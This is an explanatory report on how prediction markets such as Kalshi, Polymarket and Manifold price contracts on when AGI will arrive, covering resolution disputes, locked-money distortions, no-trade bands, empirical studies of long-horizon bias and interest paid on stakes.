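# Market designs for forecasting when AGI will arrive

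## What an AGI contract pays and what goes wrong over long horizons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Estimates of when it will arrive, if it ever does, differ by decades. Prediction markets can pool these estimates. Traders buy and sell claims on future events, and the price of a claim serves as a forecast. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, use real money, while Manifold uses play money called mana. All three list contracts on AGI.

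### Shares, prices and collateral

A YES share pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing otherwise. A NO share pays the reverse. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) gives the conventional reading of the price, which is that YES at 60 cents means the crowd puts the chance at 60 percent.

The price can be read as a probability because traders push it toward their own estimates. If YES costs 0.60 and a trader thinks the true chance is 70 percent, each share is worth 0.70 to her on average, so she buys and pushes the price up. Another trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent buys NO at 0.40, expecting 0.50, and pushes the price of YES back down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. HR NEWS reports that, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the price reflects the market's view of the odds when the market is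 liquid, meaning that people can trade readily and in large amounts. Many AGI contracts are not liquid enough to meet this condition.

Kalshi and Polymarket create YES and NO shares in pairs. If one trader puts in $0.60 for the YES share and another puts in $0.40 for the NO share, the platform holds the whole dollar as collateral, so the winner doesn't have to collect from the loser. The dollar stays there until settlement, when someone declares the outcome and the platform pays $1 for each winning share. Either trader can leave early by selling her share to someone else, but the collateral stays on the platform. Open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, measures how much money a market holds in this way. Trading volume does not, because the same share can be traded many times.

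Buyers and sellers on both exchanges trade through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to trade. In November 2026, in Polymarket's market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, YES on a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents, so a buyer of both would have paid 105.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7 cents, so the best offer to buy YES was 62.7 cents and the best offer to sell it was 68.3 cents. The 5.6-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5 percent, as the chance.

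Market makers are firms and individuals who offer to both buy and sell, and profit from the spread between the two prices. Manifold has an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price and adjusts it with each trade. How far the price moves depends on how much mana backs the formula. In Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one user bought 4,000 mana of NO and moved the price from 10 percent to 5 percent.

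New Manifold users get 1,000 mana free, and mana can't be invested outside Manifold. A trader who ties it up in an AGI question gives up other bets on Manifold, while a Kalshi trader gives up whatever the same dollars could have earned anywhere else.

### The main kinds of AGI contract

Most AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket take the form "before date X". One Kalshi series, which the crypto wallet Solflare also carries, pays if OpenAI announces by a deadline that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed YES at 15 percent for "before 2027", 26 percent for "before 2028" and 44 percent for "before 2030". Subtraction gives a forecast for each later period, with 11 percent for 2027, 18 percent for 2028 and 2029 together, and 56 percent for 2030 onward or never.

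Polymarket offers one contract for each deadline. According to the rule reproduced on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, the contract pays YES if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created an AGI. To settle the contract, Polymarket looks first to OpenAI's own statements and then to a consensus of credible reporting.

Manifold also runs arrival-date markets, in which traders spread their mana over individual years. One of them, *AGI When?*, settles to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a hard version of the Turing test, where expert judges converse with it and try in earnest to tell the machine from a person. Traders treat the last year on offer, 2049, as "2049 or later", so someone who expects AGI in 2070 buys the same share as someone who expects it in 2049. The headline date is an average over all the years, so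 it can differ from the median. One trader noticed that it stood at 2031 while the years up to 2029 already held 62 percent of the probability, which put the median at 2029 or earlier.

### Opportunity cost

Suppose a trader can buy a YES share for 0.50 and believes it is worth 0.60. Her expected gain is 0.10 whenever the contract settles. That is a 20 percent return if it settles tomorrow, but only about 3.7 percent a year if it settles in five years. If she instead put the 0.50 into something safe that paid 4 percent a year, she would have 0.608 after five years, slightly more than she expects from the share. So she doesn't trade, and the price stays at 0.50 even though she thinks it is too low. The return she could earn elsewhere is the opportunity cost of locking up her money in the contract.

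She can sell before the contract resolves, for example at 0.60 if other traders come to agree with her next month. But the same arithmetic applies to those traders, and each of them has to hope for a later buyer who will ignore it.

Manifold's series of "before year X" questions on AGI, which runs from 2024 to 2048, had a small pricing inconsistency in the spring of 2025. The question "before 2038" stood at 79 percent and "before 2039" at 78, although anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. A trader could buy YES on 2039 for 0.78 and NO on 2038 for 0.21, a total of 0.99, and be sure of receiving at least 1.00 by the start of 2038. The displayed prices are rounded, so the true gap may have been smaller. Even at face value, the trade paid one percent for a wait of up to thirteen years. By contrast, a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 had no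 wait left around its deadline, and its NO shares traded at 99.9 cents, according to Struct.

### Four failures over long horizons

The most direct problem is that traders' money is locked up, which burdens doubters more than believers when YES is cheap. When YES trades at 2 cents, a doubter must put up 98 cents to win 2, while a believer puts up 2 cents to win 98. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, an essay by an adviser to the play-money site PlayMoney, puts the ratio at about fifty to one and adds that the doubters in such markets are usually the skilled traders with large accounts. Far-fetched events therefore tend to stay overpriced. A comment from Manifold's side on the blog Astral Codex Ten concedes that long markets can be inaccurate because locking up money for ten years is not worth anyone's while.

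The long wait for settlement discourages trading, and thin trading then makes the problem worse. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement before 2027 had drawn $78,000 in volume from 504 traders. By October 28, a Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's IPO had drawn $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). The long wait cannot be the whole explanation, because the AGI contract had only half a year left to run. Still, a trader who doubts that she will find a buyer later has to plan on holding to settlement, so she faces the same problem as in the five-year case above.

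A YES position on an AGI contract pays only if AGI arrives, and the money may be worth little by then. If the world has become so rich that another dollar hardly matters, or so damaged that nobody can spend it, a trader who expects AGI has little reason to buy YES at a price equal to her own probability.

The remaining problem is uncertain settlement. Traders may not know what the person who rules on the contract will count as AGI, or whether the platform will still exist to pay them.

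### What counts as AGI

Even a word that everyone understands can cause disputes. In February 2026 the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, ran markets on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed lyrics on live television, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as performing. They had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market and over $10 million into Polymarket's, according to the law firm Steptoe. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that at least one trader complained to the federal regulator.

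"AGI" is much harder to define, and people have to fix its meaning years ahead. Manifold's series on AGI before each year defines it in a paragraph, as a system that can reason, plan, "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The creator of the series then deleted their account, and in the spring of 2025 the traders had to work out among themselves what the paragraph meant. One proposed settling the questions by the Turing-test market. Others objected that the big laboratories train their models not to deceive people, so a real AGI might fail a Turing test, and that no one had scheduled such a test. Several preferred the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a person hired to work from home can do. A critic replied that this drops the learning requirement. Traders' readings of that requirement ranged from a model that keeps good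 notes to one that constantly retrains itself.

Another proposal was to cancel the questions and return the stakes. A trader objected that the prospect of having profits clawed back years later makes Manifold worse. The user who had proposed the Turing test disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO, which shows how hard it is to find a disinterested judge once trading has begun.

The same user opened a question of his own, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, and tried to settle the definition in public first. He wrote "DO NOT TRADE IN THIS MARKET YET", but people traded anyway. One withdrew, arguing that no criteria would remove the judgment calls, and others complained that he meant to bet in a market whose rules he was still writing. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* avoids the need to settle a definition by using an annual poll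 of users, repeated until more than half say that AGI existed in the previous year. But someone has to run the poll, and a trader had to ask whether the one for 2024 was due because the creator was on a break.

Kalshi and Polymarket avoid the philosophical question by paying on an announcement. The rule in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, another Kalshi series, requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI and excludes phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". An announcement is much easier to check than the arrival of AGI, but it is a different event, since a company could announce AGI to sell a product or build it without announcing it.

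It doesn't end the arguments either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would date AGI to about this time and added, "I think it might be about this model." Under Kalshi's strict wording, such a hedged remark looks like a NO. Polymarket's rule, which refers to an official representative and a consensus of reporting, gives holders of YES shares more room to argue.

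If a trader is certain that AGI will arrive in time but sees a 10 percent chance that the ruling will go against her, a YES share is worth 0.90 to her before any discount for the wait until payout.

### Whether the platform will last

Anyone who buys a contract for 2030 is also betting that the exchange will still be open to her in 2030. For Kalshi this is uncertain, because several US states regard its sports contracts as illegal gambling, while Kalshi argues that federal regulators have the final say. In April 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. In August a panel of another, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that Nevada can enforce its gambling laws against the company, as Horney (2026) reports in *What Kalshi’s Big Court Loss Means for Prediction Markets*. Michigan then won an injunction and threatened a fine of $500,000 a day, and New Jersey asked the Supreme Court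 to decide the matter, according to Protos' *Kalshi won’t let you bet on its Supreme Court outcome*. Louisiana became the thirteenth state to act against prediction market platforms when it sued on November 12, according to CoinGape's *Kalshi Ends Advisory Deal With Donald Trump Jr*. Utah had already filed criminal charges against Kalshi.

The states are not targeting AGI contracts, but sports make up more than 85 percent of Kalshi's trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Kalshi lost that business, it might not keep a thinly traded market in 2030 shares open.

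A platform can also stay in business but remove the contract. In the autumn of 2026 Polymarket removed a question about a criminal case after a public outcry, months before its closing date and with more than $450,000 wagered, according to CBS News' *Polymarket removes bets on outcome of Cornell sexual assault case*. One Manifold question has a rule that reflects doubt about the platform's own survival. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten had amended a question on whether Manifold would ever be worth $1 billion so that it would settle NO if Manifold was "still around" in 2031 and still worth less.

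### Which designs answer which failure

Paying interest on stakes compensates traders for having their money locked up, which makes the long wait less of a deterrent to betting. Netting, which frees the collateral behind positions that cancel each other out, and Manifold's loans against open bets both reduce the amount a trader must keep locked up. These measures don't fix a vague definition of AGI.

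The main remedy for thin trading is a subsidised automated market maker. A sponsor accepts a likely loss so that there is always a price to trade at, which also lets long-term holders sell before the contract resolves.

Contracts that settle early, either on a later forecast or on a nearer event such as a benchmark score, shorten the wait and reduce the risk that the platform closes before paying out. A benchmark score also gives the judge a number to look up. But the forecast may be wrong, and the score may have little to do with AGI.

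In a loan bet, the doubter pays the believer now, so the believer does not have to wait for a prize that would come too late to be useful. The believer repays a larger sum later if AGI has not arrived. The two must trust each other, since no platform holds the money.

Conditional contracts, which refund the stakes unless a stated condition occurs, fix none of the four failures. People use them to ask a different sort of question, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives before 2030, and they can tie up traders' money for just as long as an ordinary AGI contract.

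## How locked money distorts the price of distant events

The trader who thinks YES is worth 0.60 but won't buy it at 0.50, because her money would be locked up for five years, would also decline to trade at many other prices she thinks are wrong. The full range of these prices is her no-trade band. Its edges depend on her belief, the return she can earn elsewhere and how long she must wait for the payout.

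### Deriving the band

Call the probability she gives to the event q, the yearly return she can earn elsewhere r, and the number of years until settlement T. Over the wait, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to

R = (1 + r)^T

dollars. Suppose YES costs p. She expects q from a YES share at settlement, while p invested elsewhere would have grown to pR. She buys YES only if q is larger than pR, which means

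p < q / R

A NO share costs 1 − p, and she expects 1 − q from it. She buys NO only if 1 − q is larger than (1 − p)R, which means

p > 1 − (1 − q) / R

Between these two prices she does nothing.

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 5 percent chance of happening, can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and must wait ten years for the market to pay out, so that R is 1.48. She buys YES only below 3.4 cents and NO only when YES costs more than 35.8 cents. If YES costs 30 cents, six times her own estimate, she still won't buy NO, because it costs 70 cents and she expects it to return 95 cents in ten years, while a savings account at 4 percent would turn the 70 cents into $1.04.

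The band of prices at which she won't trade is 1 − 1/R wide, here about 32 points, whatever probability q she assigns to the event. A fraction q of the band lies below her belief, and the rest lies above it. If she believes the probability is 5 percent, the price can be 1.6 points below her belief or 30.8 points above it before she trades.

Locked money can also keep two people who disagree from trading. Between them they put in $1 now, and one of them collects $1 at settlement. The believer expects a payment equal to her probability of YES, and the doubter expects one equal to his probability of NO. If $1 invested elsewhere would grow to R by settlement, both can expect to do better by trading only if their probabilities differ by more than R − 1. Over ten years at 4 percent, that is 48 percentage points. If one person puts AGI by the deadline at 60 percent and the other at 20 percent, there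 is no price at which both would want to trade.

| Years until settlement | YES prices that a trader with a 5% belief leaves alone | Gap in beliefs needed for a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% to 8.7% | 4 points |
| 2 | 4.6% to 12.2% | 8 points |
| 5 | 4.1% to 21.9% | 22 points |
| 10 | 3.4% to 35.8% | 48 points |
| 15 | 2.8% to 47.2% | 80 points |
| 20 | 2.3% to 56.6% | no gap is large enough |

*Outside return of 4 percent a year, no interest on stakes and no fees.*

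Money earning 4 percent a year doubles in about eighteen years. If a market pays no interest and takes longer than that to resolve, a trader certain of YES and a trader certain of NO would both do better to keep their money out of it than to bet against each other at 50 cents.

Planning to sell early helps little, because the next buyer must also account for having money locked up. If she buys NO at 70 cents and wants to sell it a year later, a buyer who also gives the event a 5 percent chance will offer no more than 67 cents, because the market still has nine years to run.

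"Before date X" contracts are even more lopsided, because YES can pay out soon after the company's announcement, while NO pays only after the deadline. A believer therefore expects a shorter wait than the one in the formula, which moves the lower edge of the band up towards her belief and leaves the upper edge unchanged.

### Why the pull is towards 50 percent

Most of the price range in which a trader won't trade lies on the side of their belief toward 50 percent. For example, a trader who believes an event has a 95 percent chance won't trade a ten-year contract priced anywhere from 64 to 97 percent. So the large errors that persist are mostly toward 50 percent.

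Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, traces the distortion to the unequal money at risk on the two sides of a contract. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, illustrates this with a two-cent mispricing. A YES share worth 20 cents that sells for 18 offers a return of 11.1 percent. If a YES share worth 18 cents sells for 20, a trader betting against the event pays 80 cents for a NO share worth 82, a return of 2.5 percent. With a year to wait and 4 percent on offer elsewhere, traders will buy the underpriced YES share but not the underpriced NO share, so the market corrects a price that is slightly too low but not one that is slightly too high.

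Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same bias from which traders leave the market. In their model every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it or none. Suppose YES costs 10 cents and the wait is long enough that R is 1.1. Believers stay in if they put the chance above 11 percent, while doubters stay in only if they put it below 1 percent. Most of the doubters leave, the balance of the remaining money shifts towards YES, and the price rises. The size and direction of the effect depend on how beliefs are spread. If they cluster around a single peak, as Page and Clemen think they usually do, the price moves towards 50 percent. If they were spread evenly over a range around the price, nine times as many doubters as believers would leave in this example, but a doubter's budget buys only a ninth as many shares at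 90 cents as a believer's buys at 10. Both sides would lose the same number of shares, and the price would not move.

Some of the bias would exist even if the market paid out immediately. At a price of 20 cents, a believer's $100 buys 500 YES shares and a doubter's $100 buys 125 NO shares. Each YES share must be matched with a NO share, so the market balances only if there are four doubters for each believer. If half the traders put the chance above 20 percent, the price has to rise. Page and Clemen took this result from earlier work and added the effect of waiting. In their simulated markets with 10,000 traders, waiting distorted prices most near 0 and 1.

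Their model also implies that nobody pays more than 1/R for a share, however certain they are that it will pay. At 4 percent annual interest over ten years, that ceiling is 68 cents, so YES has to reach 32 cents before a trader certain of NO will bet against it. A ten-year AGI contract could therefore trade at 30 percent even if every doubter were sure that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time.

### Evidence from Intrade

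Page and Clemen tested the theory on Intrade, a real-money exchange of the 2000s. They collected 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets that lasted about a month or longer, and compared the price of each trade with the outcome. Markets on the same election move together, so they grouped the markets into 597 competitions and drew ten trades at a time from each to keep the 2004 presidential race from dominating the results.

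Events trading at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events trading at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time. The bias was much stronger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent, and Page and Clemen have no firm explanation for this.

These figures pool trades made at all distances from settlement. When Page and Clemen split the trades at 100 days before expiry, the bias was stronger in the earlier group, in both political and non-political markets, though the smaller samples made the estimates less precise. They also fitted a curve that lets the bias vary with the number of days left, and it shows more bias further from expiry. Maresca cites the study for biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points beyond 100 days, but Page and Clemen show results for that group only in charts, and their text doesn't give this range. The 4.7 matches the gap at 20 cents for all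 horizons combined, and 10.9 is the percentage of political events priced at 20 cents that happened. Maresca also extrapolated the fitted curve to two years and got errors of more than 30 points for events with a true chance of 5 or 95 percent, which he considers implausible.

A trader could have made money from the bias. Page and Clemen looked for a pattern in the older half of their markets and tested it on the newer half, where buying everything above 50 cents and betting against everything below returned 9.55 percent on average. That gain disappears for a trader who discounts the future at 25 percent a year, which may be a realistic rate. A skilled trader who makes 2 percent a trade earns more than 10 percent from five successive trades, and she loses that opportunity if her money is locked up. People who enjoy betting also lose the chance to bet again with that money. The bias appeared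 on Intrade even though it paid bank interest on balances above $20,000. The 4 percent rate in the formula may therefore be much too low for the people who correct prices. At 10 percent, roughly the long-run return on American shares, the ten-year band for a 5 percent belief extends up to 63 percent.

The study is weaker on extreme prices. When a savings account pays 5 percent, nobody who cares only about profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a share that pays $1 in a year, yet people did. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders like to gamble or want to move the price that others see, and that these may be the only traders left in distant markets. The effect of waiting is also hard to separate from the effect of having less information, because traders know less about an event a year away than about one next week. Page and Clemen say only that their model can explain the pattern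 without differences in information. Intrade's customers also worried about more than lost interest. Rothschild and Pennock, in *The Extent of Price Misalignment*, describe a small, informally run firm that some people feared might close while holding their money.

Prices for distant events can still be useful. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, found that the Iowa Electronic Markets outperformed polls at longer horizons in the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. But those markets predicted vote shares, which are near 50 percent in a close two-party race. At that price the two sides put up about the same money, so locking it up distorts the price little.

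### Measuring the discount on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, try to measure the cost of waiting directly. They treat the price of a share as

price = belief × D

where D is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks as the wait grows. If everyone is sure that a share will pay, belief is 1 and the price is simply D. A sure thing that trades at 98 cents with half a year to go has a settlement discount of two cents, which works out at 4.1 percent a year.

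To find near-certain outcomes, the researchers selected Polymarket markets through the end of 2025 in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days. They excluded markets whose price later reversed sharply. Their main estimates also exclude markets in which traders can convert NO shares into cash early. For each length of time until payout, they took the highest prices, which they reasoned carry the least doubt, and converted them into yearly rates.

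The average rate was 3.06 percent on the highest prices, and 4.36 and 6.89 percent on two less extreme selections of prices. Before the US election of November 2024, these rates loosely tracked the interest on Aave, a crypto lending service, and showed little connection with US Treasury yields. For many of these traders, the next best use of the money was probably another crypto investment.

Gebele and Matthes then checked how much of the apparent error in distant prices the discount explains. Among shares trading at 90 cents or more, the gap between what a share eventually paid and what it cost grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days' wait. Dividing each price by D cut this growth by 48 percent at the lowest of the three rates, 60 percent at the middle one and 88 percent at the highest, where the remaining effect of the wait was too small to distinguish from zero. When they estimated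 D on four-fifths of the events and applied it to the rest, the cuts were similar, at 56 to 93 percent.

The 88 percent is the least secure of these numbers. Doubt about the outcome and discounting for locked money both push a price below a dollar, and the method can't separate them. If traders see even a 1 percent chance that the 98-cent share will fail, the implied rate drops from 4.1 to about 2.1 percent. The highest rate comes from shares at somewhat lower prices, which probably carried more real doubt, so part of what that rate appears to explain may be doubt. Testing on other events doesn't fix this, since traders would have had doubts about those too. Throwing out the markets that reversed also removes the cases in which doubters were right, which makes the remaining prices look more underconfident than they were. Gebele and Matthes accept that leftover doubt biases their rates upward.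 They describe the exercise as a test of whether the horizon effect shrinks, which it clearly does.

For contracts with more than 180 days to run, the correction brought prices about 20 percent closer to how often the events happened. But it improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, by only 0.6 percent, because most of the error in a distant forecast comes from not knowing what will happen.

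Long shots may also be overpriced for a reason other than locked money. *Makers and Takers*, a study of Kalshi, finds that cheap contracts give their buyers very poor returns, and that prices fit a model in which people modestly overestimate small probabilities. This bias would also distort a market settling next week, so the only evidence specific to locked money is that the overpricing grows with the time until settlement.

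### The market on the Second Coming

Gebele and Matthes introduce the problem with Polymarket's market *Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?*, since few traders are likely to have doubted the answer. For months NO traded at around 96 cents, which looks like a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming. Someone who put $1,000 into NO at that price would earn about 4.2 percent by the end of December, a modest reward for waiting most of a year. Traders staked some $3.3 million. The market settled NO, and Bloomberg Law reported the gain in *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

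That is close to an ordinary interest rate. A commenter on Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that NO at 97.3 cents with nine months left yielded 3.6 percent a year, when a one-year US Treasury bill paid about 4.0 percent. If so, holders of NO were earning less than they would have from Treasury bills, while also taking the risks of a crypto exchange.

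Neyman argues that buying YES in a market on Jesus's return can be a bet on other traders' need for cash. Suppose a doubter pays 97 cents for a NO share in the spring, and in November sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral race. She may sell her NO share for 95 cents to free the money. YES then trades at 5 cents, and anyone who bought it at 3 cents can sell at a profit even if Jesus doesn't return.

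Something similar had already happened in 2024. A contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky traded at 0.3 percent in late October, though Neyman thinks the true chance was about 0.1 percent. On election day the price jumped to about 1.5 percent, because holders of NO wanted their money for other election bets.

Traders also had other reasons to buy YES. Polymarket pays rewards to traders who keep offers standing in the order book, and for a contract this close to zero they must offer to buy as well as to sell, so a trader can bid for YES to collect the reward. A well-known Manifold trader who says he knows the largest YES holders calls them very smart and thinks the rewards and the demand for cash both played a part. Some buyers presumably found the bet funny, and a few may have believed Jesus would return. There was also the risk of a wrong ruling, which Neyman thinks was far below 3 percent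 because Polymarket would have stepped in, though commenters pointed to a market on a Ukrainian minerals deal that settled YES without a deal. Neyman suggested replacing the question with one titled "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025", which would remove religion as a motive and leave little except the demand for cash. Gebele and Matthes class the Jesus market as a stress case, useful for seeing demand that has nothing to do with information.

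### Applying the estimates to AGI contracts

Almost none of this evidence comes from waits as long as those of AGI contracts. Intrade's markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most. Only about 8 percent of the observations in the Polymarket comparison of horizons had more than 180 days to run. Antweiler observed that contracts rarely traded for more than a year, which the theory helps explain. In Maresca's simulated markets, where language models were the traders, a two-year wait added an error of 0.72 points, compared with about 6 points in his extension of Antweiler's model.

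Small differences in the rate matter much more over long waits. At 3.06 percent a year, the no-trade band is 3 points wide after one year and 26 after ten. At 6.89 percent, it is 6 and 49. Nobody has measured what rate traders demand for a ten-year wait. It could be higher than either of these rates, since traders would also want compensation for the chance that the exchange closes.

The correction for the Jesus market doesn't work for a contract priced in the middle of the range. If an AGI contract has four years to run, pays no interest on stakes and has YES at 44 cents, then D is 0.855 at 4 percent a year. Dividing the YES price by D gives a 51 percent chance of AGI. Dividing the NO price, 56 cents, by D gives a 66 percent chance of no AGI, and so 34 percent for AGI. The two answers conflict because YES and NO together must cost $1 today but pay $1 only in four years, so their prices can't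 both be fully discounted. When one share is nearly certain to pay, the discount is clearly on that share, but at 44 cents it isn't clear which side is discounted, and a trader could hold any belief between 34 and 51 percent and still stay out.

There is no outside measure of doubt about AGI. Gebele and Matthes also use a contract on the US government defaulting by 2027, and for that contract they can check the price of insurance against a default. The insurance costs about 0.15 percent a year, which suggests very little doubt. Nobody sells insurance against AGI that could be used this way.

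The distortion would be worst for the latest deadline in a series. If every trader put the chance of AGI within eighteen years at 90 percent, an exchange that paid no interest could show any price from about 44 to 95 percent without giving any of them a reason to trade. Anyone who read a price of 44 percent as a forecast would conclude that traders thought AGI would probably take more than eighteen years.

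## Paying interest on stakes

Locked money distorts prices because it earns nothing until the market resolves, so an obvious fix is to pay interest on it. Kalshi, Polymarket and the American broker Interactive Brokers all do this, but they differ in which positions earn interest and where the money comes from.

### What the platforms pay

Kalshi began paying interest on October 10, 2024, at 4.05 percent a year, and it pays the same rate on idle cash as on open positions in any market. It describes the payment as interest on the collateral behind each position, and the rate moves with the Federal Reserve's. This is consistent with Kalshi earning interest on the dollars it holds and passing most of it on. The rate had fallen to 3.25 percent when Maresca wrote in early 2026 and was 3.50 percent by November 2026.

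At midnight Eastern time each day, Kalshi adds a trader's cash to the value of her positions at the last traded price. It pays the accumulated interest on these balances monthly. Users outside the United States and traders whose balance averages less than $250 over the month earn no interest. Someone who put $100 into an AGI contract and kept no other money on Kalshi would therefore earn none.

ForecastEx, an exchange owned by Interactive Brokers, pays an "incentive coupon." According to Legal Sports Report, the coupon returns the interest that ForecastEx earns on collateral. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* gives the 2024 rate as the Federal Reserve's main rate minus half a point. The coupon rate was 4.33 percent when Interactive Brokers launched election contracts, according to LiquidityFinder, and 3.13 percent by August 2026, according to Interactive Brokers.

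Polymarket started paying interest later. It pays 4 percent a year from its own treasury, and only on markets it selects, as blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025) reported that September. In March 2026 it listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, the fate of national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI. It can change the rate or cap the payments at any time. Once an hour, at a random moment, it values each trader's shares at the midpoint of the bid-ask spread. The random timing makes it hard to collect interest by buying just before the valuation and selling just after it. In Polymarket's own example, a trader with 30,000 YES shares at 53 cents and 10,000 NO shares at 45 cents has $20,400 at stake and earns about 9 cents an hour, or $816 over a year.

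| Platform | Latest rate found | What earns it | Price used | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 3.50% (November 2026) | Cash and all positions | Last trade, at midnight | Kalshi, probably from interest on collateral |
| Polymarket | 4.00% (May 2026) | Positions in chosen events | Midpoint, at a random moment each hour | Polymarket's treasury |
| Interactive Brokers | 3.13% (August 2026) | ForecastEx contracts | Daily closing price | ForecastEx, from interest on collateral |

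How far a trader can rely on these payments depends on where the money comes from. Interest earned on collateral can fund them however many people trade. Rewards from a treasury cost Polymarket $4 million a year for every $100 million in eligible positions, so the programme becomes more expensive as traders hold more. A trader who buys a 2035 contract can't lock in any of these rates, but those that follow the Federal Reserve's will at least rise and fall with the returns on savings accounts and short-term government debt, which she might have chosen instead.

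### Market value or money staked

All three platforms pay interest on a position's current value, which can be very different from what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents. She put in $500 but earns interest on $250, which at 3.5 percent is $8.75 a year instead of $17.50. In Interactive Brokers' example, a share bought at 50 cents closes at 70 cents the next day and earns interest on 70 cents.

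If the platform pays interest on the market value of shares, it always owes interest on roughly the amount it holds, because the prices of YES and NO add up to about the dollar of collateral behind each pair. If it paid on the money staked, the two amounts could differ once shares changed hands. Suppose Ann buys YES for 60 cents and Bob buys the matching NO for 40 cents. The price of YES then falls to 20 cents, and Bob sells his NO share to Carol for 80 cents. Ann has staked 60 cents and Carol 80 cents, so the platform would owe interest on $1.40 while holding $1.

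Interest on market value works like a steady supply of extra shares. If a trader spends every payment on more of the same shares at the current price, her holding grows by 3.5 percent a year whatever the price does, and after ten years she has 1.41 shares for each one she originally bought. If she loses the bet, the extra shares are worthless too. Interest on the stake would be a fixed amount of cash each year, which she could keep even if she lost.

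If a wave of excitement about AGI pushes NO from 70 cents to 50, someone who holds NO therefore has a paper loss and also earns less interest. She can make up the lost interest by buying more NO at the lower price, but only if she is willing to put more money into a losing position. Thin trading is also a problem on Kalshi, because the last traded price of a quiet contract may be weeks old.

### The ten-year example with interest

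Interest narrows the no-trade band by shrinking the return that a trader gives up. Write i for the interest rate on the platform and I for what a dollar of reinvested interest-bearing shares grows to:

I = (1 + i)^T

R / I now replaces R in the formulas for the band. Over ten years, I is 1.41 at 3.5 percent interest and R is 1.48 at an outside return of 4 percent, so R / I is only 1.05.

The trader who gives the event a 5 percent chance now bets against it once YES costs more than 9.5 cents, down from 35.8 cents. Interest on the money staked would give her a similar limit of about 11 cents, if the payments also compounded at 3.5 percent. Two people will now bet with each other if their beliefs differ by at least 5 points, down from 48.

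| Return available elsewhere | Top of the band, no interest | Top of the band, 3.5% interest | Gap in beliefs needed, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 35.8% | 9.5% | 5 points |
| 5% | 41.7% | 17.7% | 15 points |
| 7% | 51.7% | 31.9% | 39 points |
| 10% | 63.4% | 48.3% | 84 points |

*Ten years to settlement, a trader with a 5 percent belief, no fees.*

The benefit shrinks quickly as the outside return rises. A trader who would otherwise own shares returning 10 percent a year still won't bet against an event with a 5 percent chance until YES costs 48 cents. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* criticizes Interactive Brokers on these grounds, claiming that a ten-year bet there needs an edge of about 20 percent over ordinary investments. The broker's half-point deduction would account for only about 5 percent over ten years. To reach 20 percent, the other investments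 have to beat the coupon by nearly two points a year, which is plausible for shares but less so for a savings account.

The band disappears for money that a trader would keep on Kalshi anyway, because her cash earns the same 3.5 percent as her positions. This may apply to people who hold a balance there for sports or election betting, but it doesn't apply to a skilled trader who has a series of short-term bets to make.

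### Stakes held in shares

Around 1990, the economist Robin Hanson proposed betting markets, which he called "idea futures", on scientific and technical questions. He saw that long bets would cost people the return on their savings, so he suggested investing the stakes until someone could judge the bet.

In one version, a trader deposits a share in a stock index fund instead of a dollar. The platform splits it into a YES and a NO, and the holder of the winning side receives the fund share and any dividends it has earned. Prices are fractions of a fund share. A doubter who thinks AGI has a 5 percent chance can buy NO for 0.70 of a fund share and expects 0.95 of one back. If she would have kept her savings in the same fund anyway, she gives up no return during the ten-year wait, and her no-trade band disappears. The platform bears no stock market risk because it holds the fund shares it owes.

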